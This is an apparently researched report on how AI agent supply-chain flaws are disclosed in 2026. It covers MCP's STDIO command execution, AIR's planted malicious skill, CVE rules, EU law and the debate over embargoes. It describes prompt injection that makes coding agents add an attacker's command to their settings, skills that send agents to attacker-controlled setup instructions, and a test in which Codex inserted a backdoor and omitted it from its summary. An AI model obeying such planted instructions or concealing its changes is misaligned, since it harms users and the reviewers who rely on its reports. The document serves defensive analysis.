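This is harmless if the user chose the command, but dangerous if an application lets somebody else choose it. OX found many such applications. In LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, a visitor could add a server without an account. Flowise and Upsonic accepted only approved commands, but OX found a way around their lists. Other products had removed the STDIO option from their settings page, but their servers still accepted it.

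Coding agents had a related problem, in which a web page containing a prompt injection could make the agent add the attacker's command to its own settings. According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, only Windsurf received a CVE number for this, because it made the change without asking the user. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked for at least one approval, so their makers considered the change allowed by the user. OX points out that users may approve the change without knowing what it contains. OX's account is inconsistent about Cursor. Its summary lists both Cursor and Windsurf as needing no click, but its FAQ names only Windsurf.

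OX Security published its findings on 15 April, 98 days after its report to Anthropic, but withheld the names of three affected products. OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* states that Anthropic knew of the plan to publish and did not object.

The figures in that title should be read with care. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a rival tool, gives 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. The total of 152 million probably counts many installations twice, because LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the library. Most downloads pose no danger unless the application lets an outsider choose the command. OX's count of 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet is more useful. The 200,000 figure is an estimate.

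### What Anthropic called expected behaviour

Anthropic declined to change the protocol but added advice to its security policy to use STDIO adapters with caution. In a reply included in OX's report and quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design a secure default. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic made no separate public statement, so the fuller version of its position comes from OX, which was criticizing it.

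Other makers responded similarly. FastMCP's developers replied that the transport is meant to start programs, and LangChain's developers said that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. Some vendors told OX that the command ran in a sandbox and could not reach other customers' data. OX accepted this but noted that an attacker could still use the vendor's computers to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other attacks.

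Under the Model Context Protocol project's current security policy, the library does not try to protect an application from a malicious server, because such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Anyone who wants to run a server with fewer privileges has to provide the isolation. Reports remain in scope if an attacker can reach the faulty code over a network connection that the library supports, or can use that code to escape a sandbox.

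The developers of the affected applications had to decide for themselves whether to make changes.

| Project | Response, mostly by OX Security's account |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | Patched |
| DocsGPT | Patched |
| Letta | Repaired its hosted service; OX still lists every downloadable version as affected |
| Upsonic | Added a warning |
| Windsurf | CVE number issued; OX lists no patch |
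| GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | CVE numbers issued; OX lists no patches |
| LangChain, FastMCP, Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot | Did not accept the report as a flaw to fix |

Published accounts of these fixes disagree. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports more than ten patched vulnerabilities, but OX's table marks only three of ten as patched. practiceoverflow's *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE* (2026) describes Windsurf's as the only real patch, but OX's table does not mark Windsurf as patched. OX also gives two CVE numbers for Jaaz, one of which belongs to Bisheng. Users of these products should check the release notes.

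LiteLLM's developers published a clear notice. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key, and that the patched version also requires an administrator's role. The public record of the CVE number dates from 15 July, three months after OX's advisory, according to *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

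Attackers have exploited this kind of mistake. LiteLLM had a feature for testing an MCP server before saving it, and the test ran whatever command the request contained. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* (2026) lists this flaw, CVE-2026-42271, as under attack by 8 June. The blog tech-for-dev reports that CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws the next day. The flaw had been public for six weeks by then. According to GitLab, version 1.83.7 fixed it too, so users who had upgraded were safe even though the protocol had not changed.

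Anthropic is right that a library for starting programs cannot determine which programs a user wants to start. The flaw in LiteLLM was that people other than its administrator could choose which programs to start, and only LiteLLM's developers could decide who should be allowed to choose. Giving each application its own CVE number also makes sense, because users upgrade the application.

But when this many development teams make the same mistake, the library is probably too easy to misuse. practiceoverflow compares the case to Log4j, a logging library with a documented feature that became an emergency in 2021, when people realized attackers could trigger it remotely. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Log4j acted on text that applications routinely logged from strangers, whereas an MCP application has to pass a stranger's text into a setting meant for commands for the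 attack to work.

OX proposed four changes to prevent the mistake, and Anthropic declined them all:

- Applications could start only servers described in a manifest, a fixed file that states what to run.
- The library could block high-risk commands by default.
- Developers could have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using commands that change.
- Registries could require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

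OX's own tests count against the second proposal, since OX got around the lists of approved commands in both Flowise and Upsonic. The dangerous mode looks better because it would make developers notice when they were choosing something unsafe, though it would not stop a determined one, and it would take little work to add. Anthropic's best argument against it is that existing applications would break until their developers updated them. That is a real problem, but a long warning period could reduce it. The protocol's Security Interest Group still lists isolating STDIO processes as one of its topics, so the design may change.

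OpenAI had already made a similar argument to NVIDIA in August 2025. NVIDIA's testers had built a malicious code package that rewrote AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for OpenAI's Codex. The new instructions made Codex insert a backdoor into a program and omit the backdoor from its summary of the changes. According to practiceoverflow, OpenAI replied that a malicious package running at that stage can already do anything, so rewriting the file doesn't significantly raise the risk. That is true of the machine running the package, but the argument doesn't account for the risk to a colleague who relies on the agent's summary when deciding whether to accept the changes.

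### Whether every prompt injection is a flaw

The security researcher Michael Bargury argued in mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025) that people report too many prompt injections as flaws. Companies that make agents ask researchers to report successful injections privately, as they would report a software flaw. Bargury objects that a private report is useful only if the company can fix the problem, and that nobody can fix prompt injection. A company can block one prompt, but somebody will find another, often on the same day.

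He therefore thinks that calling the first prompt "fixed" is worse than useless, because customers will believe they are safe. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. Customers have to weigh power against risk when they decide how much an agent should be able to do, and they need to see convincing attacks before they can decide sensibly.

Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. Researchers share each new virus quickly, usually as a hash, rather than reporting it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, and nobody considers malware solved because one hash is on a blocklist. He thinks researchers should still report mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a company can repair.

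OpenClaw follows a similar rule. Its developers usually close a prompt injection report without changing any code, unless the attacker also got past a control. The Windsurf case shows why the exception matters. No one can guarantee that Windsurf's agent will never follow malicious instructions in a web page, but Windsurf can make the agent ask the user before it changes a setting that runs commands.

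The best reply to Bargury starts from that exception. A finder who has made an agent send a private file to a stranger often cannot tell whether the cause is the model's general susceptibility to manipulation or a missing check that the company could quickly add. The company can find out by looking at the code. A short private report takes the finder little effort, and if the company says it won't change anything, the finder can publish the finding and include that response.

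The comparison with malware also fails for hashes. A virus's hash is safe to publish, but a prompt's hash would be nearly useless for defence because changing one word of the prompt changes the hash. The full prompt is an attack that anyone can copy. Bargury could answer, probably correctly, that a competent attacker would soon write another one, but publishing the prompt also helps people who couldn't have written it.

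Bargury is right about the word "fixed", though. A company that blocks a prompt should tell customers that it blocked only one example, and what an attacker could still do with a different prompt. His approach is also the right one for a malicious skill whose attack consists of a few English sentences, because the agent's maker has nothing to patch.

### AIR's planted skill

Some researchers test registries and agents by publishing a fake malicious skill and seeing who installs it. The best-known test, by Air Security (styled AIR), reached about 26,000 agents, according to the company. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published it for the company on 22 June 2026 and said it took less than an hour to prepare.

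AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviewed users about their brand and then designed a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes. The skill was accepted after a few days, so it appeared under the collection's star count. AIR then bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

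The skill sent agents to a website for setup instructions. AIR owned the site, though its address included the name Stitch. At first the site led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to give instructions to download and run a script, which emailed the user's address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR reported that the skill had passed every scanner it tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those used by skills.sh, all of which checked only the files submitted to them. ClawHub's scanner did better with a nearly identical skill, but only partly succeeded. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) shows a verdict of "suspicious" from 19 April, two weeks before skills.sh first recorded AIR's skill, and Implexa's *brand frontend* shows that the setup instructions had the same wording. The scanner flagged that the skill might install packages and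 ask for a key without declaring either, but otherwise rated it as probably what it claimed to be.

Anyone can check that the skill existed, the collection accepted it and registries listed it. AIR is the only source for the number of agents, the presence of corporate accounts among them, and the claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. AIR was about to launch its own marketplace for skills and advertised it at the end of the report, so it had a commercial reason to want a large number.

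Public install counts cast doubt on AIR's figure of 26,000 agents. Claude Marketplaces' *brand-landingpage* showed 25,400 installs in mid-May, and skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 27,500 in early July. AIR says it counted agents by the emails its script sent. For 26,000 emails to come from at most 27,500 installs, somebody would have had to use the skill, an agent obey the changed page and the script run successfully for about 95% of installs. That seems far too high, especially as some people install a whole collection and use only a few of its skills.

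An innocent explanation may be that some people copied the skill straight from GitHub, which the install counters might miss. But AIR's figure is so close to the public count that it may be a count of installs. AIR could settle the question by publishing how many different addresses it received, without the addresses themselves.

### Consent

The people who installed brand-landingpage agreed only to use a design tool, not to take part in a security test, run AIR's script or give AIR their email addresses. The volunteers who maintain the GitHub collection didn't agree to distribute a test attack. Employers whose staff installed the skill had an outsider's code on their machines without knowing it.

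AIR could argue that asking permission first would have ruined the experiment, because people behave differently when they know about a test. It could also argue that criminals were already using the same method, and that a harmless demonstration might persuade companies to check skills before a harmful one reached them. These are serious arguments, but they justify only as much intrusion as the experiment needed.

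AIR could have done much of this work without unwitting users. It could have tested the scanners on a private copy of the skill. The Hacker News notes that the security company Trail of Bits had shown three weeks earlier that a malicious skill could pass several of the same scanners, as well as ClawHub's. AIR's original contribution was to measure how far such a skill would spread, which it could have done by counting visits to its own website, without running anything on users' machines. A visit would not have proved that the agent would obey a harmful instruction, but AIR could have tested that on its own computers.

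OX Security's test of MCP registries was less intrusive. OX submitted a malicious test server to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. The registries' decisions gave OX its main result before any user had to install anything. SecurityWeek names GitHub's registry as an exception, which suggests that a registry can catch such submissions if it checks them. OX still took up reviewers' time without permission, and the terms of the official MCP Registry forbid tests of this kind.

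A researcher can get permission to test a registry without spoiling the test. Companies often test their staff with fake phishing emails that only one or two managers know about in advance. A registry's security lead could likewise approve a planted skill, keep it secret from the reviewers, and delete it before the public sees it.

### Whom AIR told, and who should clean up

The Hacker News does not report that AIR told GitHub, the registries, the collection's maintainers or the users before publishing. AIR may have contacted some of them privately, but the listings show little sign of it. skills.sh still listed the skill about two weeks after the report. In late July Tessl listed it with a quality score of 19 out of 20, and Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 30,624 installs. If Vibe Index and skills.sh use the same counter, people installed the skill about 3,000 more times in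 July, after AIR had publicly called it a fake. Hoppe found the file still in the GitHub collection on 23 September.

AIR could not delete a file from somebody else's collection, but it could have asked the maintainers to do so on the day it published. The maintainers and registries could also have acted on the news reports, but AIR had the first duty to get the skill removed because it had put it there.

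Unlike most registries, AIR had the email address of every user it counted, so it could have told each of them what had happened and how to delete the skill, and then erased the addresses. Neither The Hacker News nor the public listings mention whether it did.

AIR must keep the website's address registered for as long as copies of the skill exist. If it stops paying, somebody else can buy the address and give instructions to every agent that still has the skill. AIR demonstrated the same danger in a later study called SkillJacking. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR found 925 skills that depended on dead links, registered the missing addresses and took control of about 134,000 agents. Sequoia has invested in AIR, and AIR released its own skill scanner on the day it published the study, so the 134,000 figure warrants the same caution as the 26,000.

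Registering an abandoned address can protect people, as it did when Aikido claimed the missing npm package. But AIR now has to keep the addresses it registered or persuade the publishers of 925 skills to remove the links. In the meantime, it should tell the registries which skills are affected. Before uploading a planted skill, a researcher should set an end date, identify a person at the registry who can delete the skill, and set aside enough money to keep any website the skill uses.

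## Common practice, formal standards and legal duties

The people who disclosed malicious skills in 2026 had no standard written for this purpose, but they made many similar choices. The table compares ten disclosures. It leaves out AIR's planted skill because AIR was both its publisher and its finder.

| Disclosure | Told first | Still live at publication | Held back | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
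| Koi, 1 February | ClawHub | Some | Publishers' accounts | Most, by 5 February |
| OpenSourceMalware, 1–3 February | ClawHub and Peter Steinberger | Most, at least in the GitHub copy | Little | Most, by 5 February, but not from the GitHub copy |
| Snyk on clawdhub1, 4 February | Not stated | Yes | Little | An earlier version, on 3 February |
| Snyk's wider audit, 5 February | Not stated | At least eight | Some active or sensitive cases | Not stated |
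| Liu and colleagues, February | Two registries | Ten of 157, when the paper was submitted | Publishers' names, links and full samples | All 157 listings |
| Cohen on omnicogg, 6 March | Not stated | Yes | Little | The skill, after Unit 42 reported it |
| Unit 42, June | ClawHub | No | Most publishers' accounts | All five skills and their accounts |
| Zenity Labs, August | Vercel and Microsoft | No | Little | Listings and repositories, within 12 hours |
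| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | Unknown | Names and links | Unconfirmed |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | The registries | Unknown | None of the confirmed skills | Not stated |

In seven of the ten cases, the finders told a registry or a hosting company before publishing their findings. The other three accounts don't mention a private report. None of the ten accounts mentions writing to the publisher first or agreeing on a publication date. Finders have in effect adopted the npm and PyPI routine for malware, even when they call it "responsible disclosure".

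Finders differ most on whether to publish while people can still install the skill. The companies that did so all published in February or March. Unit 42 and Zenity Labs published later in the year, after the skills had been removed. Finders may have become more willing to wait, but the registries had also become quicker to remove skills, which made waiting easier. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

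They also differ in how they identify a skill. Koi listed 341 skill names without the publishers' accounts, and its file hashes were for the malware the skills installed, not the skills themselves. Some names were as plain as "update" and "poly", so a user who found a skill called "update" on a laptop could not tell from the list whether it was the malicious one. Unit 42 also left out most accounts, but it gave hashes for several of the skills, so users can identify those.

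Almost no one published the dates needed to judge how quickly registries respond. Zenity's account is the only one in the table that gives a removal time in hours. If all finders published when they sent their report, when they got a reply and when the skill was removed, later finders could roughly estimate how long to wait before warning users.

### What the formal guidance covers

The main international standard on disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, gives vendors requirements and recommendations for receiving vulnerability reports and publishing advisories. It works well for a flaw in ClawHub's own website, where OpenClaw is the vendor, but less well for a skill built as an attack, because the nearest equivalent to a vendor is the attacker.

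The CERT guide is also about unintended flaws, but its advice on unresponsive vendors and on flaws already under attack is still useful for vulnerable skills. FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, has guidelines for flaws that affect several parties. These come closer to fitting malicious skills, because someone who finds one often has to contact a registry, a code host and a payload host. But the guidelines mostly cover how vendors can prepare fixes and publish together. With a malicious skill, there is no fix to prepare, and making GitHub wait for a slow registry would only leave the files up longer.

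OpenSSF's guidance for package registries fits skill registries better. In 2024, its working group on software repositories and CISA wrote a set of security principles, which recommend that registries let users report suspicious packages and also look for malware themselves. A skill registry could adopt most of these principles unchanged. However, they are voluntary and were written for registries that host the packages they list. An index that only links to skills on GitHub can follow all of them and still be unable to delete a malicious file, because GitHub hosts it.

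### CVE numbers and malicious code

The CVE rules are the most explicit about malware. Rule 4.1.7 keeps "deliberately malicious code" out of the CVE list, so a skill built as an attack gets no CVE ID. Under Rule 4.1.8, hijacked products "MAY" count as vulnerabilities, so the organization assigning the ID decides.

The WordPress plugin Rank Math SEO PRO shows how the second rule works. According to *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, copies of version 3.0.123 contained malware if they were downloaded between the evening of 15 October 2026 and the next morning, a window of about 11 hours. The plugin received CVE-2026-111862 on 19 October. Because only some copies were infected, users could not tell from the version number alone whether they were affected. A CVE number for a hijacked skill would have the same problem, so its advisory should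 include file hashes and download times.

CIRCL's *Embedded Malicious Code* lists a GitHub advisory for jquey, an npm package that stole private login keys and command histories. The advisory is outside the CVE system and has an identifier beginning with GHSA. "Embedded malicious code" is also a category in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, with more than 500 records attached to it. This makes the boundary between malware and flaws seem less clear than the CVE rules suggest, but a malicious skill still isn't something its publisher could patch.

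Under CVE rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method normally doesn't count as a vulnerability. If an attacker rewords a skill until ClawHub's scanner passes it, the scanner has made a mistake but probably has no flaw that qualifies for a CVE ID. The CVE Program makes an exception for a specific flaw in how the developers built the detector. This exception might apply to the padding in omnicogg if a scanner skipped the large file and then reported the skill as clean.

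The other rule is that insecure default settings should usually count as vulnerabilities, particularly if they are surprising or poorly documented. A CVE authority may decide otherwise when a default is well documented and widely known. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, which could be classified either way under this rule. The documentation supports not counting it as a vulnerability, but many people who install an agent have never read its security policy.

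The CVE Program lists common elements of a disclosure policy, such as trying to notify the supplier and setting an embargo, but lets each authority choose its own policy. A CVE number therefore does not show that the finder notified anyone privately.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's proposal

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has drafted a proposal for a body that would assign identifiers to flaws in AI agents. Such a body could help with disputes like the one over MCP's STDIO transport.

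A draft does not give a new body the authority to issue CVE numbers. The body would first have to write down which vulnerabilities it covers and get the CVE Program's approval. The program publishes approved scopes in its list of partners, so anyone can check whether the body has been accepted. Even after approval, the organization with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If Anthropic and OpenAI cover their own agents, the new body would mostly handle products that no other authority covers.

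It also could not give CVE numbers to most malicious skills, because rule 4.1.7 would still apply. It could issue its own identifiers, but these would be useful only once scanners and agents looked them up. Adding a category for malicious skills to OpenSSF's existing database seems like less work.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

None of this guidance can force a registry to answer a report. Two EU laws impose duties that might require an answer, although neither deals specifically with agent skills.

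The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and hardware on the EU market. Most of them start in December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The manufacturer must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

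A malicious skill that uses only the powers the user gave the agent probably does not count as exploiting a flaw in the agent. But Article 14 also covers severe incidents affecting a product's security, including those that could lead to malicious code running on users' systems. If an attacker took over a software company's account and poisoned a skill that the company supplies to its customers, the company would probably have to send an early warning within 24 hours, which is much shorter than any disclosure deadline in common use.

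These duties fall on manufacturers, which in this law means those who supply a product under their own name in the course of business, even for free. This includes companies that sell agents in the EU, but generally not someone who publishes a free skill as a hobby. Attackers may technically be covered too, but they won't file reports.

A volunteer registry is mostly outside the Act. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, state that merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as placing it on the market. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use can count as a "steward", which has lighter duties. A steward must report exploited flaws to the extent that it helps develop the software, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. It cannot be fined for failing to report them.

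It is less clear whether a skill is software under the Act, which defines software in terms of computer code, because some malicious skills contain only English sentences. A lawyer could argue that the sentences work as code because an agent carries them out, or that they are a document. Until a court or regulator decides, a company that supplies skills would be wise to assume that skills count as software.

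Anyone may report a vulnerability or threat voluntarily under Article 15. A finder who gets no answer from a registry can therefore send the evidence to a national response team, even if the registry has no duty to report.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is more useful to someone who wants a malicious skill removed. Article 16 requires hosting services to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. In a complete notice, the sender explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact web address and their own name and email address, and states that they believe the notice is accurate. The host must acknowledge the notice, decide without undue delay, and tell the sender its decision.

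Most malicious skills should count as illegal content, because EU countries must make it a crime to distribute programs designed mainly for certain computer attacks. A skill like money-radar is harder to classify because it stole no data, so the case against it would probably depend on rules about misleading consumers.

The law sets no deadline in hours. A host is normally not liable for what its users upload if it doesn't know the content is illegal, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the content and fails to act promptly. A notice that makes the illegality obvious counts as knowledge. A finder reporting a skill in the EU should therefore include every element that Article 16 lists, even if the registry's own form has no field for them. The registry could much more easily dispute later that it had knowledge if the finder had only sent its founder a social media message asking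 them to look at some malware.

Article 17 requires the host to give the publisher a statement of reasons for a removal, if it knows how to contact them. The statement is due only when the restriction takes effect, so the registry does not have to warn an attacker beforehand. Article 17 also exempts deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, which might cover an account like hightower6eu.

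The Act applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. GitHub is clearly a hosting service, and ClawHub probably is too, because it stores the skills that publishers upload. The operator of an index such as skills.sh could more easily argue that it is not a hosting service, because hosting means storing information for the person who provided it, and the skill files are on other sites.

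Articles 16 and 17 apply to hosts of any size, although small companies are exempt from many of the extra rules for online platforms. An unpaid host might be exempt, because the law covers services "normally provided for remuneration", but the money can come from advertisers instead of users. A company that runs a registry to promote its business would have trouble claiming this exemption. A few volunteers with no income from the site would have a better case. They might still be liable under national law if they knowingly left malware online, so they should act on a good notice anyway.

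| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells an agent in the EU | Must report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Applies if it also hosts other people's skills |
| Company that runs a registry | Applies to software it supplies, such as an installation tool | Must handle notices if it hosts the skills; less clear for an index |
| Foundation that supports open-source software | Lighter reporting duties, no fines | Depends on whether it hosts skills as an economic service |
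| Volunteers with no income from their registry | Hosting alone does not bring them under it | Probably outside, but not certain |
| Finder | No duty; may report voluntarily | No duty; may send notices |

### Finders with something to sell

Most of the companies in the first table sell protection against the threats they described. Koi ended its report on the ClawHub campaign by offering to show how its product would have caught the attack. Unit 42 lists the Palo Alto Networks products that protect customers from the skills it found, and the list now includes Koi's product. The headline of a Zenity press release announced both the discovery of dozens of malicious skills and the launch of a service called AI Total.

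This isn't necessarily bad. Somebody has to pay for the work, and Koi audited ClawHub when nobody at ClawHub was doing so. But the first company to publish gets most of the attention, and a rival may be looking at the same skills. Koi and OpenSourceMalware published on the same day. A finder who waits a week for a registry to respond may lose that attention to a rival, while users suffer most of the harm from a mistaken or badly timed report.

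The same incentive encourages reporting large numbers, which may explain Snyk's headline about 1,467 malicious payloads. Academic researchers have this incentive too, since a new scanner looks better if it finds malware that the others missed.

Still, commercial finders can delay publication when the wait is short. Zenity's researchers found the Paperclip skills while preparing a talk for Black Hat, a large security conference, so they had a strong reason to want publicity, but they reported the skills first and waited only hours for their removal. Registries can probably influence finders more by answering quickly than by asking them to be responsible.

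Registries could also offer finders some of the credit they want. A removal notice that names the finder and links to their report would give a company a reason to wait for the notice. It would also let users check the evidence.

### The 2026 debate on embargoes

AI has started to weaken the case for embargoes on ordinary software flaws. The issue was debated on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described an unending stream of reports from people using language models to search for flaws. Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a widely used system for running cloud services. He was tempted to give up on keeping such reports private and to assume that anyone could find the same flaws with the same tools.

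Several maintainers had seen signs of this. Lang (2026) of Red Hat replied that independent groups were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Greg KH (2026) was seeing duplicate reports on the Linux kernel within the few days it took to merge a fix. Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer, had already stopped waiting and now releases each fix after removing unneeded details from its description, because he thinks embargoes "now play against security". Every day of delay leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw.

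Stanley added practical reasons for working in public. His projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, but they had so many private reports that people were accidentally breaking embargoes early. Some developers were also putting embargoed details into public AI services to help write fixes. Many more people can also help when a report is public.

He also passed on three arguments from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes. First, some AI companies promise not to learn from business customers' prompts. Second, new data takes about six months to reach a model, which is longer than the embargo. Third, using these models takes time and money, so "anyone could find it" may be an exaggeration. The first two arguments are about a model leaking one person's report to another. They don't rebut Lang and Greg KH's point, because two people can run the same model on the same public code and find the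 same flaw without any leak. The third argument was stronger, but the duplicate reports show that plenty of people were willing to spend the time and money.

Not everyone on the list had the same experience. ROI AI (2026), which had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, objected that Stanley had not called any of them duplicates. It was also disappointed that OpenStack had made one serious report public, and said it would not have sent the report if it had known this would happen. This is one finder's complaint, but some finders will stop sending reports if maintainers publish them without the finder's agreement.

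Quiet fixes can also harm downstream users. In an exchange with Greg KH, Yves-Alexis Perez pointed out that such fixes hide security changes from people who build other products on the software. These developers cannot check every change in every project, and they miss some important ones when nobody points them out.

On 6 May Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, proposed in a message quoted by Tarreau that any security bug found by AI should be public. The rule then went into the documentation for Linux 7.1, as Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reported. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The finder should not publish a reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the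 bug) but can give it to maintainers who ask. According to Coopersmith (2026), developers of three DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to have reached similar conclusions.

This is a fairly small change from past practice. Linux distributors share reports of unpublished flaws on a private list run by Openwall. The list's 44 embargoes from January to July 2025 lasted about seven days on average, and the longest lasted 20. The kernel's developers will delay a finished fix for seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. They were debating whether to give up about a week of secrecy, whereas a company used to Project Zero's 90 days would give up much more.

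### What the debate means for skills

The mailing list discussion was about unintentional flaws, so its conclusions apply most directly to vulnerable skills. A skill is short, its files are usually public, and a language model can read thousands of them cheaply. If one person uses a model to find that a skill passes web page titles to a shell command, someone else probably will too. In that case, it is hard to justify waiting six weeks for a publisher who doesn't respond, as CERT/CC's guidance allows. One or two weeks would give an active publisher enough time to change a few lines.

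A quiet fix like Tarreau's would work badly for skills, though. People who copied a skill's folder by hand won't get the new version automatically, and without a notice they have no reason to look for it. The publisher should announce the fix when releasing it, but should not include a ready-made attack in the announcement.

The debate changes less for malicious skills, because the attacker already knows what the skill does. But a long private investigation becomes riskier, because another finder may publish before the registry has removed the skill or the hosting companies have saved their logs.

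Registries also face the large number of reports that prompted the debate. The Linux kernel documentation says that AI-assisted reports are often too long and exaggerate the consequences, and that some are so poor that overloaded maintainers have to ignore them. ClawHub's automated review rated 25,504 skills suspicious. If finders reported each one and a moderator spent five minutes on each report, the work would take more than 2,100 hours, about a year for one full-time employee.

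AI can also help sort reports. Walton (2026) quoted Anthropic's suggestions that models check reports for accuracy, group duplicates and draft fixes, but cautioned that a project relying on them needs thorough tests. Grouping would save a registry a lot of work at little risk, since comparing hashes is enough to find exact copies. Letting a model reject reports is more dangerous, because the skill it reads may contain instructions telling it that nothing is wrong. A moderator should at least look at any report that includes the harmful line and a record of what the skill did when run.
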